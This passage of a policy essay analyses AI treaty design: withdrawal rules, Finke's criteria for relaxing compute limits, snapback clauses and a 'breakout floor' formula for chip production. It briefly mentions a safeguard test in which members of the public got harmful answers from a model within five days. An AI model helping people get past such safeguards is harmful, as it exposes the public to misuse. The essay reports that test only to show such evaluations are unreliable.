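To keep states from leaving, the draft relies mainly on threats. A state that cooperates is less likely to face "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. A state that left could still face these actions, and would lose the right to buy AI chips from members. Such threats might deter a small country that imports its chips, but they would be much less credible against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and their own suppliers. Scher and colleagues themselves point to North Korea, which left the NPT and built a bomb despite UN sanctions.

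The rule could still provide early warning. A departing state remains a party for 12 months, so if it had not begun to remove its equipment after three, the other parties would have nine months left to act on the breach. The November 2025 paper makes removal a duty during the notice period but does not clearly make it a condition of leaving, so a state might ignore the duty, wait out the year and claim to have left. Helfer explains that a withdrawal that does not meet the treaty's conditions has no legal effect, and the state remains a party that may be in breach. The rule would work better if withdrawal took effect only after inspectors certified that the equipment was gone, because a state that kept its fabs would then still be under the cap.

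Who approves the arrangements is also a problem. In the paper, the equipment must go to a place under control that the Executive Council has approved, and the council's first members are the United States and China. The article does not address whether a departing member keeps its vote. If it does, China could block every proposed destination for its own machines. In the version on If Anyone Builds It, an international agency decides instead. Its council would have 15 members and decide most matters by majority, so the others could outvote a departing state.

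Scher and colleagues list stronger measures that they left out of the draft. Each side could install switches that let it permanently disable the other's chips, or new chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Both ideas require locks that engineers have not yet made reliable. Their third suggestion, keeping important AI infrastructure in other countries that could confiscate it, needs no new technology. From the agreement's first day, it would lower the number of accelerators a state could seize, whereas Article XV does so only after the state has decided to leave. But Washington and Beijing would have to trust the host countries with some of their most valuable assets.

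### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke considers a limit on the computing power used to train an AI, rather than on chipmaking, and asks when governments should relax it. He judges each possible condition by four criteria. Accuracy means the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen. Verifiability means everyone can tell when a state or the world has met it. Preservation of sovereignty means a government can leave the agreement if it changes its mind, and precedent means earlier treaties have used something similar with success. He gives accuracy the most weight, then sovereignty, then verifiability, then precedent. He bases this order on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

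| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One AI project shared by many countries | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
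| Conditions that the parties write later | – | – | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition with high accuracy, but nobody knows how to measure it well. Finke describes a test of safeguards against misuse in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a model. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had relied on the original test would have relaxed its limits too early. An absence of incidents is easier to check, but someone who opposes relaxing the limits could deliberately cause an incident.

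One proposal is to start with a fixed term of five years and use that time to write better conditions for relaxing the limits. The parties would set up an organisation to propose the conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The parties would then need to agree to them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

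Finke takes the two-stage design from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its members first committed to research, then agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves faster than ozone loss, he would apply the limits from the start and postpone only deciding the conditions for relaxing them. He wants the parties to approve those conditions because some will worry about AI more than others, and an independent body might choose rules that were too strict or too lax for them. If unanimous approval seemed unlikely, a chosen group of parties could decide.

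This is a sensible way to deal with ignorance about what would make AI safe, but it gives a lot of power to a government that wants the limits to end. Since an extension needs agreement, that government could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extra two years and get the same result as a five-year sunset clause. In a chip agreement, a company that expected this could start building a fab at the end of year two, take 36 months to finish it and open it on the day the cap ended. The NPT's approach would be safer. If the parties could not agree on conditions, the existing limits would continue for another fixed period.

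Finke would also let a state leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. His example is an outside state that has obtained enough chips to match the signatories and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period might keep the signatories bound by their limits while the outsider caught up. He would include no withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

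A four-month notice period would be short compared with other treaties. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, so roughly seven in ten had a longer one. But those agreements cover many subjects, and the NPT and New START required only three months' notice.

By his reasoning, a chip agreement could have a notice period of one or two years. An outsider that wanted to overtake the signatories' chip production would have to build fabs, which takes about three years instead of four months, so the signatories would still have time to respond. They could also respond without leaving the agreement. The 1936 naval treaty that followed Washington let its members raise their limits if an outsider built bigger ships, and in 1938 they used this clause to raise the battleship limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000. A similar clause in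 a chip agreement would let the parties raise the cap together and keep their inspections.

### Snapback clauses

A snapback clause restores old penalties automatically after a complaint unless governments vote to stop it. This means the states that oppose the penalties have to win a vote, whereas normally the states that want to punish a breach have to win agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, for example, the other parties to a multilateral treaty must agree unanimously to suspend it as a whole in response to a material breach, although a state especially affected by the breach can suspend it towards the offender. Under the snapback clause in the Iran deal, Russia and China could not stop UN sanctions from returning in 2025.

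In the breakout calculation, snapback shortens the time governments need to agree on a response. The earlier example allowed four months for this. If penalties returned 30 days after a complaint, the total response time would fall from ten months to about seven. The highest safe output would rise from 250,000 accelerators a month to

1,000,000 ÷ (7 − 6) = 1,000,000.

The gain is this large only because the state needs six months to make its first accelerators, which leaves it very little production time before the penalties take effect. If its lines already made accelerators, the safe output would rise from 100,000 a month to about 143,000. Both figures assume that penalties take four months to work. Stopping sales of lithography machines would probably take much longer to affect a state that had already installed the machines it needed.

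Snapback could instead restore a cap that governments had loosened. Fabs would then have to cut wafer starts, but the extra accelerators made under the looser cap would remain, so breakout time would not return to its earlier level unless the agreement also removed them.

A snapback power should last longer than the cap it protects. If both end on the same day, governments may use the power early for fear of losing it, as Britain, France and Germany did with Iran. But once the cap expires, higher production is no longer a breach, so the power needs a different trigger, possibly a fall in calculated breakout time.

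### A breakout floor

A breakout floor is a rule that lets limits loosen only while calculated breakout time stays above an agreed minimum. The version here is an illustration, not part of any treaty. Its nearest precedent is the Iran deal's 12-month target, which the negotiators combined with fixed expiry dates. A breakout floor would drop those dates and let limits loosen only while breakout time stayed above 12 months.

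The formula for the highest safe output needs only one change, with the floor in place of the response time:

largest r = (Q − S) ÷ (floor − c − L).

Q is again the threshold quantity and S is the stock within reach. The fixed delay, c + L, is six months, or zero if the lines already make accelerators. With a floor of 12 months and 25 accelerators per wafer, the permitted wafer starts are as follows.

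| Situation | Wafer starts a month if the lines must switch | Wafer starts a month if they already make accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1,000,000, no stock | 6,700 | 3,300 |
| The same threshold, 400,000 accelerators within reach | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Threshold falls to 333,000 after a year, no stock | 2,200 | 1,100 |
| Threshold of 333,000, 400,000 accelerators within reach | None | None |
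| Threshold rises to 5,000,000, no stock | 33,000 | 17,000 |

The floor would reward a state for reducing the stock of accelerators within its reach. If a state with 400,000 accelerators moved them all to a country that its rival trusted, its limit would rise from 4,000 to 6,700 wafer starts. A sunset clause offers no such reward, because the cap ends on the same day whether or not the state has reduced its stock.

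The rule would be much harsher for the real United States and China. Both already have more than the threshold of a million H100-equivalents, so no cap could meet the floor until they had moved enough accelerators out of reach. Even a state with no stock could produce only about 83,000 a month under the rule if its lines already made accelerators. Huawei's estimated output in 2025 was below that limit, and Nvidia's was about four times the limit.

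If better algorithms kept lowering the threshold, the floor would amount to a permanent cap that shrank each year. The Iran deal shows a milder form of this difficulty. Iran's 5,060 centrifuges already put it about 12 months from a bomb's worth of uranium, so a 12-month floor would never have let it add capacity, and Iran would surely have refused. A six-month floor after year 10 would have let it double its capacity but no more, which might have been easier to negotiate.

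Under a floor, governments could allow a lasting increase in production only if they solved one of the underlying problems. They might develop dependable locks for existing chips, learn to respond faster and so accept a lower floor, or conclude that a larger number of accelerators was safe. Finke's conditions on preparedness would apply to that last decision. The parties could raise the threshold when they agreed that AI had become less dangerous, then use the formula to convert the new threshold into wafer starts.

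To be useful, the calculation would have to count the most wafers a fab could start with all its installed tools, not the number it actually starts. It would also have to allow for changes in the threshold before a new fab opens. In the earlier example, a company orders tools 24 months before a new fab starts its first wafer. If the threshold falls threefold a year, it will be a ninth of its present size by the time the fab opens, so an expansion that meets the floor when the tools are ordered could be far below it by opening day. Inspectors should therefore check large tool orders against the figures expected for the opening date.

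### Who would have to agree on the numbers

Different groups would have to supply the inputs to this calculation. Governments would have to choose the threshold and the length of the floor, since both depend on how much risk they will accept. Inspectors could measure wafer capacity, yields and the time it takes to switch a line, if chipmakers let them see figures that are normally trade secrets. The stock of accelerators within a state's reach would be the hardest input to determine. Inspectors could count the declared accelerators, but intelligence agencies would have to estimate the hidden ones and might not want to reveal their methods to a rival.

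The number of chips China could make could depend heavily on which estimate of its smuggled chips the parties used. Under a 12-month floor, if China's lines were already running and it had moved all its declared accelerators out of reach, Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents would allow it to make about 59,000 a month. The high estimate of 1.6 million would allow none. The United States would want to use the high figure to be safe. China would object that it could not prove it did not have the chips.

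Yields and chip performance should be easier to settle. Iran's enrichment plan relied on the IAEA to measure its newer centrifuges, and a chip agreement could likewise leave these measurements to a technical body staffed by both governments.

If Anyone Builds It offers a possible procedure for changing the threshold. The head of its proposed agency could change the limits on training runs and chip clusters immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority. In the November 2025 version of the draft, the Executive Council can veto changes made by the technical body. This veto would suit Washington and Beijing better, but either could then block a new threshold that would reduce its own production.

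The agreement would therefore need a default in case the two governments could not agree on new figures. The state that wanted to make more chips would gain by stalling if the old figures stayed in force while algorithms improved, and the state that wanted fewer would gain by stalling if the cap tightened by a fixed percentage each year. Automatic tightening protects warning time better, but a government that expected to lose from it would be more likely to give notice and leave.
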